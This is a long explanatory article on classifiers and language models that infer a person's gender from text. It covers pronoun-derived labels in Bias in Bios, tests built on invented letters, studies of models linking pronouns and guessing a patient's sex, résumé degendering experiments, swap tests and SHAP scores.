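If a recruiter used this classifier to find surgeons, women would make up an even smaller share of the candidates than they do of surgeons in these data. Across occupations, the fewer women there were, the worse the classifier did on them compared with the men, with a correlation of 0.85. Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but the correlation only fell to 0.74.

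The classifier predicts occupation, and the gender labels only sort people into groups, so this comparison isn't circular. A few random labeling errors would mix the groups slightly and make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

To isolate the effect of the explicit cues, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the full test biographies, removed the first names, and swapped the other cues for their counterparts, such as "she" for "he". They then checked how often the predicted occupation changed:

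| Occupation classifier | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 5.5% |
| Averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) | 12.2% |
| Neural network | 4.6% |

The test set had 99,335 biographies, so even 4.6% is about 4,600 people. Some of the changes followed stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier classified correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. Of the male paralegals it classified correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

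Only the edited words differed, so they must have caused the changes in the predictions. Removing the first names may account for part of the effect, which the test did not measure separately. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the swap shows only what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words. If the person were of the other gender, much else in the biography might also be different.

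A model can still use words that were deleted from its training data. The network trained on scrubbed biographies assigned high attention weights to "she" when the researchers tested it on full ones. They attribute this to its word embeddings, which were trained on other web text that included the word.

### Other sources of gender labels

Labels can also come from people's own answers, official records, names or annotators. The source affects the meaning of a near-perfect score, even when the text still contains its pronouns:

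| Source of the label | What it records | What near-perfect accuracy would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in the same text | The writer's choice of words | The classifier reproduces the labelling rule |
| Self-report | The person's own answer | The text's gender cues nearly always match people's answers |
| Administrative record | The entry on a document | The cues nearly always match the documents, some of which may be out of date |
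| First name | The usual gender of people with that name | The classifier reads the name, or the other cues nearly always match it |
| Annotator | Someone else's impression | The classifier reproduces annotators' judgements, including their mistakes |

Self-report is the best source of labels if the aim is to label people as they identify, and it removes the circularity. A near-perfect score on self-reported labels still isn't evidence of inference, because the classifier may only be counting pronouns. But the score on the recommendation letters does show that the letters' wording almost always agreed with the applicants' own answers, which a circular score could not show.

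Curated databases can be as accurate as administrative records for public figures. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) checked 500 Wikipedia biographies by hand and found no errors in the gender taken from Wikidata. But a study can mix labels from different sources. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) compares Wikipedia's language editions and takes gender from Wikidata for most of them. For 893,380 people in the English edition, it instead uses labels that Bamman and Smith made by counting gendered words. A difference between the English edition and another could therefore partly reflect the source of the labels.

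Labels made from names are also circular if the classifier can read the names, and they work poorly across cultures. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that many Chinese and Turkish first names are gender-neutral and that Western name lists often fail elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about what a name-based label means. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) treats it as the gender that other users are likely to perceive, partly because some women choose male-sounding usernames to avoid bias. This definition suits a study of how a community treats its members. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) argues that name tools assign a binary sex category, much as a forensic scientist estimates sex from a skeleton, and miss the social identity that distinguishes gender from sex.

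Annotators can only record what they perceive. *VisoGender* (2023), a set of labelled photographs, calls its labels "perceived gender presentation" for this reason. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) adds that an automatic labeller that agrees well with annotators will repeat their subjective judgements at scale. With text, an annotator who sees "she" and writes "female" is applying the pronoun rule by hand. Dinan and colleagues' instructions to crowdworkers gave "my friend and her dog" as an acceptable rewrite, so the people who made that test set sometimes added the pronoun themselves.

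In Dinan and colleagues' study, an earlier classifier supplied the gender labels for restaurant reviewers, and the researchers kept only the reviews it labeled with very high confidence. Their own classifier's scores on these reviews therefore measure agreement with the earlier classifier, which may differ from accuracy about the reviewers' gender.

### How recent studies describe the Bias in Bios labels

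Bias in Bios is still widely used, often without a reminder of how its gender labels were made. Of six studies from July 2025 to October 2026 that use it, only *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) mentions the source of the labels when describing the data, calling gender an attribute "inferred from pronouns".

Three others, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), *MUtE* (2026) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), use the word "annotated", which could suggest that someone had checked each person's gender. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) states that 46.1% of the people in its sample "are women". *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) lists the attribute simply as gender. Readers have to follow the citation to the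 original paper to find out where the labels came from.

The fact that the labels came from pronouns may get lost when people share copies of the data. LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a slightly smaller copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the proportions of men and women without mentioning pronouns. The study that discloses the source of the labels has the same number of training biographies as this copy, 257,478, so its authors may have used the copy and found the source elsewhere.

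The omission matters less for *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, which compares the occupations that models predict for women and men, because pronoun labels are a reasonable way to form those two groups. It matters more for Akbari and colleagues, who try to remove gender from a model's internal states and then test whether a classifier can still recover the label. If the biographies still contain their pronouns, that classifier may mostly be detecting "he" and "she", as may any other probe trained on them.

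## What would count as inferring gender

When the labels come from an independent source, a near-perfect score means the classifier can find the right answer in the text. Whether it infers that answer depends on what "infer" means.

### The argument from the pronoun count

A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. A classifier labels nearly every text correctly.
2. The pronoun-count rule, which understands nothing, would also label nearly every text correctly.
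3. If a method without inference can reach a score, that score is not evidence of inference.
4. The classifier's score is therefore not evidence that it infers gender.

The claim about the pronoun count is empirical and can hold for some datasets but not others. It holds for Wikipedia biographies, but the study of recommendation letters does not show whether it holds there.

The claim about evidence is nearly right. A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose a classifier that infers gender has a 95% chance of scoring above 99% on some set of letters, and one that counts pronouns has a 90% chance. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing such a score should then put the chance of inference at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, up from 50%.

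The argument doesn't show that the classifier only counts pronouns, since different methods can reach the same score.

### Reading "she" as a skill

A defender of the classifier can reply that a competent person would also rely on "she". Someone who reads "she completed her training in Leeds" and concludes that the applicant is a woman has not cheated, and it would be odd for them to ignore the pronoun and study the adjectives instead.

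Working out whom a pronoun refers to can also be hard. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tests this on sentences with more than one possible answer. On its strict measure, GPT-4o identified the intended person in 43% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 38%. People were right about half the time with both masculine and feminine pronouns and names, while the models did worse on the feminine ones.

This reply is right that using pronouns is legitimate. But a classifier deserves credit for working out whom they refer to only if it does so, and on most letters a simple count gives the same label. A useful definition should therefore allow pronouns as evidence but require the classifier to use them as evidence about the right person:

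*A classifier infers a person's gender if its answer depends on evidence about that person, changes when that evidence changes, and is no more confident than the evidence allows.*

Inferring gender covers linking, which means working out whom an explicit cue describes, and estimating, which means judging from implicit cues how likely someone is to be a man or a woman. The pronoun-count rule does neither, because it treats every pronoun in the text as evidence about the subject. The definition concerns only how a classifier behaves, so it doesn't require consciousness or humanlike understanding.

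### Three tests on invented texts

Each part of the definition suggests a test. A classifier should give the right answer when pronouns for other people outnumber the subject's, and when cues about the subject conflict. When the evidence is weak, it should express uncertainty. These invented texts show what simpler methods would do:

| Text | Pronoun count | First pronoun | First name | Answer the text supports |
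|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes kept our clinic's accounts. His wife founded it. She raised the money for a second building, and her research won her a prize. | Female | Male | None | Male |
| She founded our clinic, and her research won a prize. But I am writing about her husband, Reyes, who kept the accounts. I would hire him again. | Female | Female | None | Male |
| James Whitcombe joined the hospital in 2019. She runs the night shift and trains new nurses. | Female | Female | Male | Female |
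| A 54-year-old accountant has had a dry cough for three weeks. The lungs sound clear. | None | None | None | Not stated |

Reyes needs both versions because a classifier could pass the first by copying the earliest pronoun. The test also needs examples with the genders swapped, in which a woman kept the accounts and her husband won the prize. Otherwise, a classifier that always answers "male" would pass.

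James Whitcombe's case tests whether a classifier follows the name or the pronoun, and a classifier that only counts pronouns passes easily. A harder test would be "On stage James is Ruby, and she sings, she dances and she insults the front row. At home he is a plumber." Counting pronouns gives "female", but the text suggests a man who goes by "she" when he performs.

For the patient with a cough, a definite answer would be a guess. If the classifier can give probabilities, its answer should be close to the share of women among similar patients. The usual way to check this over many texts is to compare confidence with accuracy. A researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

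ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the other two terms are that group's accuracy and average confidence. If a classifier is 90% confident about 100 texts and gets 60 right, its error is 0.30, whereas with 60% confidence its error would be 0. A low error is not enough to show that a classifier infers gender, because one that ignores every text can also achieve it. Of the recommendation letters, 69% were about men, so always answering "male" with 69% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

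### Pronouns for other people

The 2024 experiments with the accountant and the taxpayer are the closest large study to the Reyes texts. Gautam and colleagues tested 37 versions of language models, most of which had to choose among "he", "she", "they" and "xe", so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Given only the sentence that introduced the accountant, the models scored above chance, and the best reached 95%.

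The researchers then added up to five sentences about the taxpayer. With all five, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell to 37% accuracy, while MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads text in both directions, still scored 87%. The taxpayer's pronouns outnumbered the accountant's by about five to one, so a model that only counted pronouns would score close to 0%. Llama 2 was doing more than counting, but not reliably. When models of its type made mistakes, they mostly repeated the taxpayer's pronoun.

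Even MosaicBERT's score isn't clear evidence of linking. Gautam and colleagues point out that the accountant always comes first, so a program that returned the first pronoun in the text would score 100%. Some questions also contain other clues, so a model might match "janitor" with "mop" because the words often occur together, without following who did what.

German makes the task easier in principle, because "Tierärztin" can only mean a female vet. The seven models in *GRUFF* almost always chose the matching pronoun when the sentence about the vet stood alone. When the text also mentioned someone else, 57% to 95% of their errors repeated that person's pronoun, even though the noun next to the gap still indicated the vet's gender. The percentage depended on the model and the number of added sentences.

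Newer training methods have helped only a little on this kind of problem. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) found that training models to work through mathematics, code and logic in steps improved their handling of pronouns, but their scores were still just above random guessing.

Even when a model correctly links an occupation to its pronoun, the link may be shallow. Trinley and colleagues note that the model may pair the two only because they occur in the same introductory sentence, so it could fail on a more difficult text.

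In all these studies, models had to choose a pronoun, and a model might do better if asked directly for Reyes's gender. But the results are a good reason to test a classifier on such letters before assuming that its 99% accuracy on ordinary letters applies to them.

### Names that conflict with pronouns

*Do They Understand Them?* includes a test much like the case of the woman named James. It consists of 19,800 short texts such as "Abigail was very outgoing. She likes swimming." Five models had to say whether the person was male, female or non-binary. Some of the texts paired "he" with a typically female name, or "she" with a typically male one:

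| Model | Correct for "he" with a female name | Correct for "she" with a male name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 91.5% |

Claude averaged 95.6% over all 13,200 mismatched texts. The largest failure, on texts that combined "he" with a female name, barely affected this average because there were only 600 such texts. Another 10,800 used rarer pronouns such as "xe", which Claude handled well.

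The scores also don't show which wrong answer Claude gave. If it answered "female", it followed the name. If it answered "non-binary", it may have inferred that from the conflict between the name and the pronoun. That inference wouldn't be absurd, since a person's pronouns don't always indicate their gender.

Pronoun counting could explain the high scores, because the prompt told the models to answer from the pronouns and each text described one person. The pronoun-count rule would get every "he" and "she" text right. GPT-4o's results are good evidence that it doesn't just read the name, but they don't show whether it infers gender or counts pronouns. Testing that would require a text about someone named James in which most of the pronouns refer to James's colleagues.

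### Texts without gendered pronouns

A model that only counted pronouns could not assign a gender when a text contained none. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with such texts. They collected 640 short texts, mostly messages, emails and notes, from 100 writers in Ireland, India and the United States. Each centred on a person identified by a name, job, title or family term. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, rewrote every text once as journalism and once as humour.

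The researchers distinguished misgendering, where a rewrite changes the gender stated in the original, from gendering, where it adds a gender the original didn't state. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in less than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she". For example, they referred to a nurse as "she" and a doctor as "he". If the noun had no clear stereotype, they chose "he" more often than "she".

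Copying the original pronoun would be enough to explain the low rate of misgendering. But the models also added pronouns where there was no "he" or "she" to copy. They must have used the nouns or other implicit cues, so they could do more than count pronouns. However, a job title rarely establishes someone's gender, and the models didn't express that uncertainty, whereas a careful writer would have left the gender open.

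The journalism prompt may have led to more additions, because it encouraged the use of pronouns. When models rewrote a text, they also sometimes replaced a man's "he" or "his" with neutral words, as they did for a male florist, but only when the pronoun went against the job's gender stereotype or the job had no gender stereotype.

*ProText* doesn't test linking, because most of its texts concern only the main person and the writer. Kotek and colleagues left out texts about several people because the writers found them confusing to produce. They mention seeing models mix up the genders of different people in such texts, but they didn't measure how often.

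### Guessing a patient's sex

Some medical studies have asked models directly for a label that the text doesn't support. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They removed all mention of sex and asked four models to answer "male" or "female", ten times per case. In a second experiment, the models could also abstain. At the middle of three settings for randomness, the results were:

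| Model | Answered "female" when it had to choose | Abstained when it could |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

Forced answers alone don't show that a model was confident, because it had no way to express uncertainty. When forced to choose, GPT-4o mini chose "female" most often, but it abstained every time it had the option. DeepSeek still assigned a sex in 42% of its answers when it had the option to abstain, although the descriptions contained no explicit cue.

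Forced choice also makes small leanings look large. All four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology answer "female" and every cardiology and urology answer "male". If 60% of the patients who fit a description are women, "female" is always the best guess, so a model that has learned the correct rate could answer "female" every time. Rheumatoid arthritis, for example, is more common in women, even if doctors should investigate the same symptoms the same way in both sexes.

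The figures for specialties also rest on very few cases, since 50 descriptions spread over 44 specialties leave most specialties with only one. The ten answers to each description are not independent, but the confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's 70% is 66% to 75%, roughly what 500 independent answers would give. If a model gave the same answer to a description every time, there would be only 50 independent results, and the interval would be about 57% to 83%.

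A model should abstain when a description is neutral, but a model that always abstained would also pass a test made up only of neutral descriptions. A complete test would include descriptions that state the patient's sex. Even if a model abstains correctly, sex may still affect its other answers. When Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex, the lists of likely diagnoses for otherwise identical men and women contained different conditions in 58% to 78% of cases. Some of that difference may be chance, since the lists overlapped less when the researchers increased the randomness of the answers.

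Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, converted notes on the jobs, families and habits of 958 French patients into gender-neutral lists. For example, they gave a nurse's job in both its masculine and its feminine form. Nine models then rated each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant "uncertain".

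Most of the models leaned towards "male" for manual workers and "female" for clerical, sales and service workers. Nine people who rated a sample of 100 patients made similar associations. Five of them often guessed a gender, while the other four mostly stayed near "uncertain".

Ngo and colleagues summarise each model's leaning in a bias score. If x is the model's rating, the score is in effect

bias = sign of the average of (x − 4) × √(average of (x − 4)²)

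The score measures how far a model's ratings are from 4 ("uncertain"), whether or not they are correct. A model that always answers "uncertain" scores 0, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25, a strong leaning towards "male". Because 52% of the patients were men, a model that confidently identified every man and woman would average slightly above 4 and score +3, the maximum bias towards men. Separating inference from bias requires comparing the ratings with the patients' recorded genders, and preferably checking calibration too.

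### Guessing the author's gender

Author gender is a useful comparison because a classifier usually has to rely on implicit cues, although an author may state their gender directly, as in "I'm a mother of two".

Those cues can be informative. In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American Twitter users and labelled the users' gender by first name. A model that used only the 10,000 most frequent words and symbols predicted the label correctly for 88.0% of users. The tweets averaged about 640 per person, which is far more text than most letters contain. Signs of a female author included emoticons, "omg" and "husband", and signs of a male author included swear words and "wife". An earlier study of blogs that they cite reached 80.5% accuracy.

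Language models can guess a writer's gender without training on labelled examples. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo could infer several facts about people, including gender, from their dating profile essays. People write profiles to describe themselves, which should make this easier. But the model was also about 80% accurate in an informal check on student essays about set topics. Removing words that gave away the writer's gender lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

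Gender is much harder to predict from other texts, such as the European Parliament speeches, on which models only slightly beat the majority baseline. These studies used different models, labels and amounts of text, so they don't show a trend over time. But they show that a classifier can estimate gender from implicit cues in some kinds of writing, with scores well below 99.9%. If a classifier that predicts the gender of the person described scores that high, its accuracy probably comes mostly from explicit cues.

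An apparent gender difference in style may also come from the type of text. Bamman and colleagues describe Herring and Paolillo's study of blogs, in which women seemed to use a more personal style and men a more informational one. Women wrote more diary blogs, while men wrote more blogs that commented on links. Within each type of blog, the difference in style disappeared. A classifier trained on all the blogs could do better than chance by recognising diaries, but it could then label a man's diary "female".

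### Group statistics and individual people

A statistical inference can be valid for a group and still be wrong about one of its members. Suppose that "delightful" occurs in 6% of letters about women and 4% of letters about men. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of the word on the odds that a letter is about a woman:

odds after reading the word = odds before × (6% / 4%)

If 31% of the letters are about women, the odds that a letter is about a woman start at 0.31/0.69 = 0.449. The word "delightful" raises them to 0.674, which is a probability of 40%. Over many letters, women would make up 40% of the applicants described as "delightful", so any one of those applicants is still more likely to be a man.

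Even strong evidence about a group supports only a guess about one of its members. If 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women, a classifier that labels every nurse "female" is right 80% of the time and mislabels every man. It is sound to estimate that about 800 of 1,000 such nurses are women, but a guess that a particular nurse is a woman has a one in five chance of being wrong. That guess becomes a stereotype when a classifier presents it as fact, or keeps it after the text has referred to the nurse as "he". The 80% must also come from the right population, since a rate from American hospitals may be wrong for military medics.

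One text in *ProText* describes Eli Thompson cooking dinner "for the husband", and GPT-4o's rewrite has Eli preparing dinner before "her husband" comes home. The guess has some basis as a statistic about groups, because most people with husbands are women and "husband" was a sign of a female author on Twitter. But Eli is usually a man's name, and the original gave no pronoun. Nothing in the rewrite shows that the model guessed.

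Bamman and colleagues found that the Twitter users their classifier mislabelled had fewer friends of their own gender than other users did. Some groups also wrote in ways that went against the overall pattern for their gender. A classifier that is right about 88% of people can therefore be wrong much more often about particular kinds of men and women.

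## Removing or swapping the cues

The invented letters about Reyes test one kind of evidence at a time. To find out what a classifier uses in ordinary letters or résumés, a researcher can edit the texts and compare its answers before and after. There are three main ways to do this:

| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove cues from the test texts only | What did the existing classifier rely on? |
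| Remove cues from all the texts and train a new classifier | How much information about gender remains? |
| Swap some cues, such as "he" for "she", and keep the rest | Which cue wins when they conflict? |

Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence as log-odds, where a positive total favours "woman" and 0 means even odds. In a letter about a woman, the pronouns contribute +6 and everything else +1, so the total is +7, which is a 99.9% probability of "woman". Removing the pronouns lowers the total to +1, or 73%. Replacing "she" with "he" changes the pronouns' contribution to −6 and the total to −5, or 0.7%, so the label changes to "man".

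The changed label shows that the pronouns outweigh the rest of the letter, but not that the classifier ignores the rest. A classifier that used only pronouns would change its label too, as its total went from +6 to −6. The average of the original and swapped totals would be 0 for that classifier, but it is +1 for the one that also uses the rest of the letter. A swap test should therefore record scores as well as labels. The average is only a rough guide, because real models don't simply add up cues.

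### Why retraining matters

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed with photographs how much the two kinds of removal can differ. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with an average colour, an existing classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs edited the same way reached 63.5%. The edited photographs still contained most of the useful information, but the existing classifier had never seen images like them.

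Deleting words can cause the same problem. A classifier trained on full letters may do badly on "completed training in Leeds, and patients trusted" both because "she" and "her" are missing and because the sentence is strange. One check is to delete the same number of ordinary words from another copy of each letter. If accuracy falls just as far, the missing pronouns may not be the reason.

Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different classifier, which may learn cues that the original ignored. If the new classifier scores 70% on the edited letters, they contain information about gender that the original may never have used. Alexander and colleagues retrained models on their recommendation letters after replacing the explicit cues with female ones, so that every applicant became "she".

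Both kinds of removal can miss a cue that has a duplicate. If every letter about a woman contains both "she" and "Ms", deleting only one may leave accuracy unchanged. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend removing information in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

Prompting a language model involves no training step that a researcher could repeat on edited texts. Editing the model's input shows what affects its answers, and training a separate classifier on the edited texts can show what information remains in them.

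### A study of 709,000 résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used both kinds of removal to find out whether an employer could hide applicants' gender from screening software. Their 709,000 résumés came from applicants to eight American IT firms who had reported their own gender. Applicants write about themselves, so names and implicit cues matter more in résumés than in recommendation letters.

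Men and women in the data also had different jobs and skills. To reduce this difference, the researchers paired each man's résumé with that of a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills and job titles, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés, half from each gender.

They then trained a classifier on each version of the text:

| Résumés | Removed from the text | Classifier | AUC | AUC within the same job |
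|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | Word-frequency | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Matched | Nothing | Word-frequency | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Matched | Names, email addresses and links | Word-frequency | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Matched | Also 29 gender words | Word-frequency | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Matched | Also hobbies | Word-frequency | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Matched | The same | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The last column compares only people who applied for the same vacancy. In the overall figures, matching accounts for 0.03 of the fall from 0.88 to 0.75, and removing names and contact details accounts for another 0.07. Removing hobbies made almost no difference.

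BigBird is a transformer, a type of neural network that reads words in context. Its AUC of 0.82 shows that the stripped résumés contained more information about gender than the word-frequency model had detected. A low score after removal therefore applies only to the kind of classifier tested.

Parasurama and Sedoc suggest that BigBird could use meaning and writing style. It also used obvious gender cues that the researchers had left in the text. Their list of 29 gender words to delete included "he", "she", "him" and "her", but not "his", "brother", "mom", "lady" or "actress", which were all among BigBird's most predictive words. They also deleted "fraternity" and "sorority" but left the Greek letters in these student societies' names, so "psi" still indicated men and "zeta" women. The word-frequency model had access to the same cues, so they don't explain why BigBird did better.

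The researchers next removed the words most predictive for BigBird. Its AUC was 0.76 with 5,000 words removed, 0.64 with 20,000, and 0.54, close to chance, with 40,000. They edited only the test résumés and didn't retrain the model, so the result shows that BigBird depended on those words or couldn't handle such damaged text. It doesn't show that gender had become unrecoverable, because a new model trained on the stripped résumés might have used other cues.

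This also affects their practical advice. They trained another model to predict which applicants would get a callback, and found that they could lower the gender AUC to about 0.7 without making those predictions worse. An employer who trained new screening software on the edited résumés might get a different result, because the software could learn to use the remaining gender cues.

### Controlling for occupation

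Suppose a dataset has 500 nursery teachers, 90% of them women, and 500 electricians, 90% of them men. A classifier that only recognises the job is 90% accurate, even if the men and women in each job write identical résumés. With equal numbers of men and women in each job, its accuracy falls to 50%. A study of how women and men describe themselves therefore has to control for occupation, or it may only measure who does which job.

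Job history helps software guess gender from an anonymous résumé, but it helps less when comparing applicants for the same vacancy, because they tend to have similar backgrounds.

In *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such controls using 6.9 million Chinese résumés. Their language model predicted gender from applicants' summaries of their work experience with 80% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers balanced the samples by occupation, degree and age, accuracy fell to 72%, so these characteristics accounted for about a quarter of the model's 30-point lead over guessing. Accuracy was lower for applicants with higher degrees.

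In a smaller study, balancing the occupations mattered more than removing names and pronouns. Yang, Njoto and colleagues (2022), in *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*, collected 1,789 CVs from American workers who had stated their gender. They trained classifiers on 1,503 of these, and on 1,118 with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The macro F1 scores were:

| Classifier and text | All occupations | Balanced occupations |
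|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (word frequencies), full text | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Without names and pronouns | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Without any named entities, such as schools and places | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa (a transformer), full text | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Without names and pronouns | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Without any named entities | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Removing names may have had little effect because the researchers had already asked people to leave their own names out. The balanced set was also smaller, which could explain part of the drop. RoBERTa's scores varied widely between training runs, so a single run could easily have been misleading. Its 0.57 is weak evidence that removal worked, both because of this variation and because removing even more text brought the average back up to 0.66.

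Broad occupation groups also leave some differences between women's and men's CVs. In education, typical words in women's CVs included "child" and "elementary", while men's included "technology" and "lead". Yang, Njoto and colleagues point out that women and men in the same group often have different jobs, and that the women's jobs tend to be lower-ranking. A classifier trained on the balanced set could still be identifying women by jobs such as primary-school teaching.

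### What removal leaves behind

Researchers often use software to find names, and its error rates differ by gender. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019) found more errors on female names. *Behind the Mask* (2022) found that Amazon's tool did better on female-associated names and Google's on male-associated ones. A missed name can reveal its owner's gender, and unequal error rates make the presence of any missed name a cue too. If a tool misses 4% of women's names and 2% of men's, two thirds of the missed names in a balanced dataset belong to women.

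*In the Name of Fairness* (2023), a study of medical records, reports that some methods for finding names work better when the surrounding words match a name's usual gender. These methods might therefore miss more names in records of people whose pronouns don't match their names.

Pronouns are difficult to replace because "her" can mean either "his" or "him". *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example "her teacher was proud of her", which should become "his teacher was proud of him". If a script tries to make letters neutral by changing "him" to "them" and every "her" to "their", "I gave him the report" becomes "I gave them the report", but "I gave her the report" becomes "I gave their the report". A classifier retrained on these letters can learn that "gave their" indicates a woman. Changing both "he runs" and "she runs" to "they runs" doesn't reveal gender, because the error is the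 same for men and women.

Better rules take the neighbouring words into account. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) change "her" to "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and to "his" otherwise. They note that these rules can still fail on unusual sentences. A language model can handle more cases but makes its own errors. In *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023), a study of fairy tales, the software split "didn't" in two before passing it to GPT-3.5, which treated "didn" as a masculine word and changed it to "dida".

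Even a correct neutral word can keep its association with one gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had five language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles. They gave each profile 20 male and 20 female names, so the same qualifications appeared under male and female names. They then removed the names and merged gendered job titles, so that "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (male and female specialist) both became "Fach-mann/-frau".

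Classifiers trained on word frequencies still identified the gender of the missing name in 82.5% of GPT-4o mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which pointed to women. In GPT-4o mini's résumés, the merged form "Fach-mann/-frau" pointed to men. The model had probably written "Fachmann" for many of the men and "Fachkraft" for many of the women. Merging "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" hid the masculine ending but not the choice between "Fachmann" and its synonym "Fachkraft".

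Replacing all three words with the same one would remove this cue, though a new classifier might find others. The classifier for GPT-4o mini's résumés used only about five words on average. A classifier can therefore score highly on text without explicit cues by doing something very similar to counting pronouns, with "Fachkraft" instead of "she". Since the applicants' qualifications were the same, a high score also reflects differences in how the language models wrote about people with male and female names.

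### Swapping one person's cues at a time

De-Arteaga and colleagues' swap test on occupation classifiers changed all the listed gender words in a biography. The rules in Demir and colleagues' study also change words about everyone in a text. For a gender classifier, this can't separate counting from inference, as a shorter version of the Reyes letter shows:

| Words swapped | Text after "Reyes kept our clinic's accounts." | Pronoun count | Answer the text supports |
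|---|---|---|---|
| None | His wife founded it. She won a prize for her research. | Female | Male |
| All | Her husband founded it. He won a prize for his research. | Male | Female |
| Only the pronoun for Reyes | Her wife founded it. She won a prize for her research. | Female | Female |
| Only the words for the spouse | His husband founded it. He won a prize for his research. | Male | Male |

Swapping all the gender cues changes the answer both for a classifier that links pronouns to the right person and for one that counts pronouns. Changing only the pronoun for Reyes should change the linking classifier's answer but not the counting classifier's, because most pronouns remain feminine. Changing only the words for the spouse makes most pronouns masculine but gives no reason to change the label for Reyes, so only the counting classifier's answer should change.

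Names need to be swapped separately from pronouns to show which cue causes a model's errors. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored low on texts that combined "he" with a female name. The female names rather than "he" must have caused the low score, because its accuracy with "he" was 98.5% when the name was male and 99.8% when it was unisex.

Leaving a name unchanged is useful when the aim is to create conflicting cues, but it is an error when the whole text should change gender. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) checked 500 sentences produced by a dictionary swap and found errors in 22 (4.4%). Most were mismatched pronouns, such as "she" for a male baseball player.

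Sometimes cues have an effect only when they are changed together. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked language models to rate the urgency of emergency patients, then changed each patient's first name and stated gender. For two models, they also tested these changes separately. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated women's urgency more often than men's even when only the stated gender changed. Gemini 3 Flash did so only when the name changed too.

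Some answers change by chance, which Young and Matthews measured by giving a model the same prompt again. Gemini's rating changed in 0.4% of repeats, compared with 11.7% of cases after the swap, so chance explains very little of the effect.

### What a SHAP score means

Researchers often remove or swap the words that most affect a classifier's predictions. To find these words, Parasurama and Sedoc used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. It averages how much the prediction changes when the word is added to different combinations of the other words.

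Suppose a letter has two cues, "she" and "Ms". The classifier gives a 50% probability of "woman" with neither word and 98% with either one or both. Adding "she" raises the probability by 48 points if "Ms" is absent and by nothing if "Ms" is already there. Its score is the average:

½ × (98 − 50) + ½ × (98 − 98) = 24 points

"Ms" also scores 24 points, so "she" and "Ms" together account for the full rise of 48. But deleting "she" from the letter doesn't change the prediction, because "Ms" is enough to produce it. A word can therefore have a high score even if the prediction doesn't depend on it.

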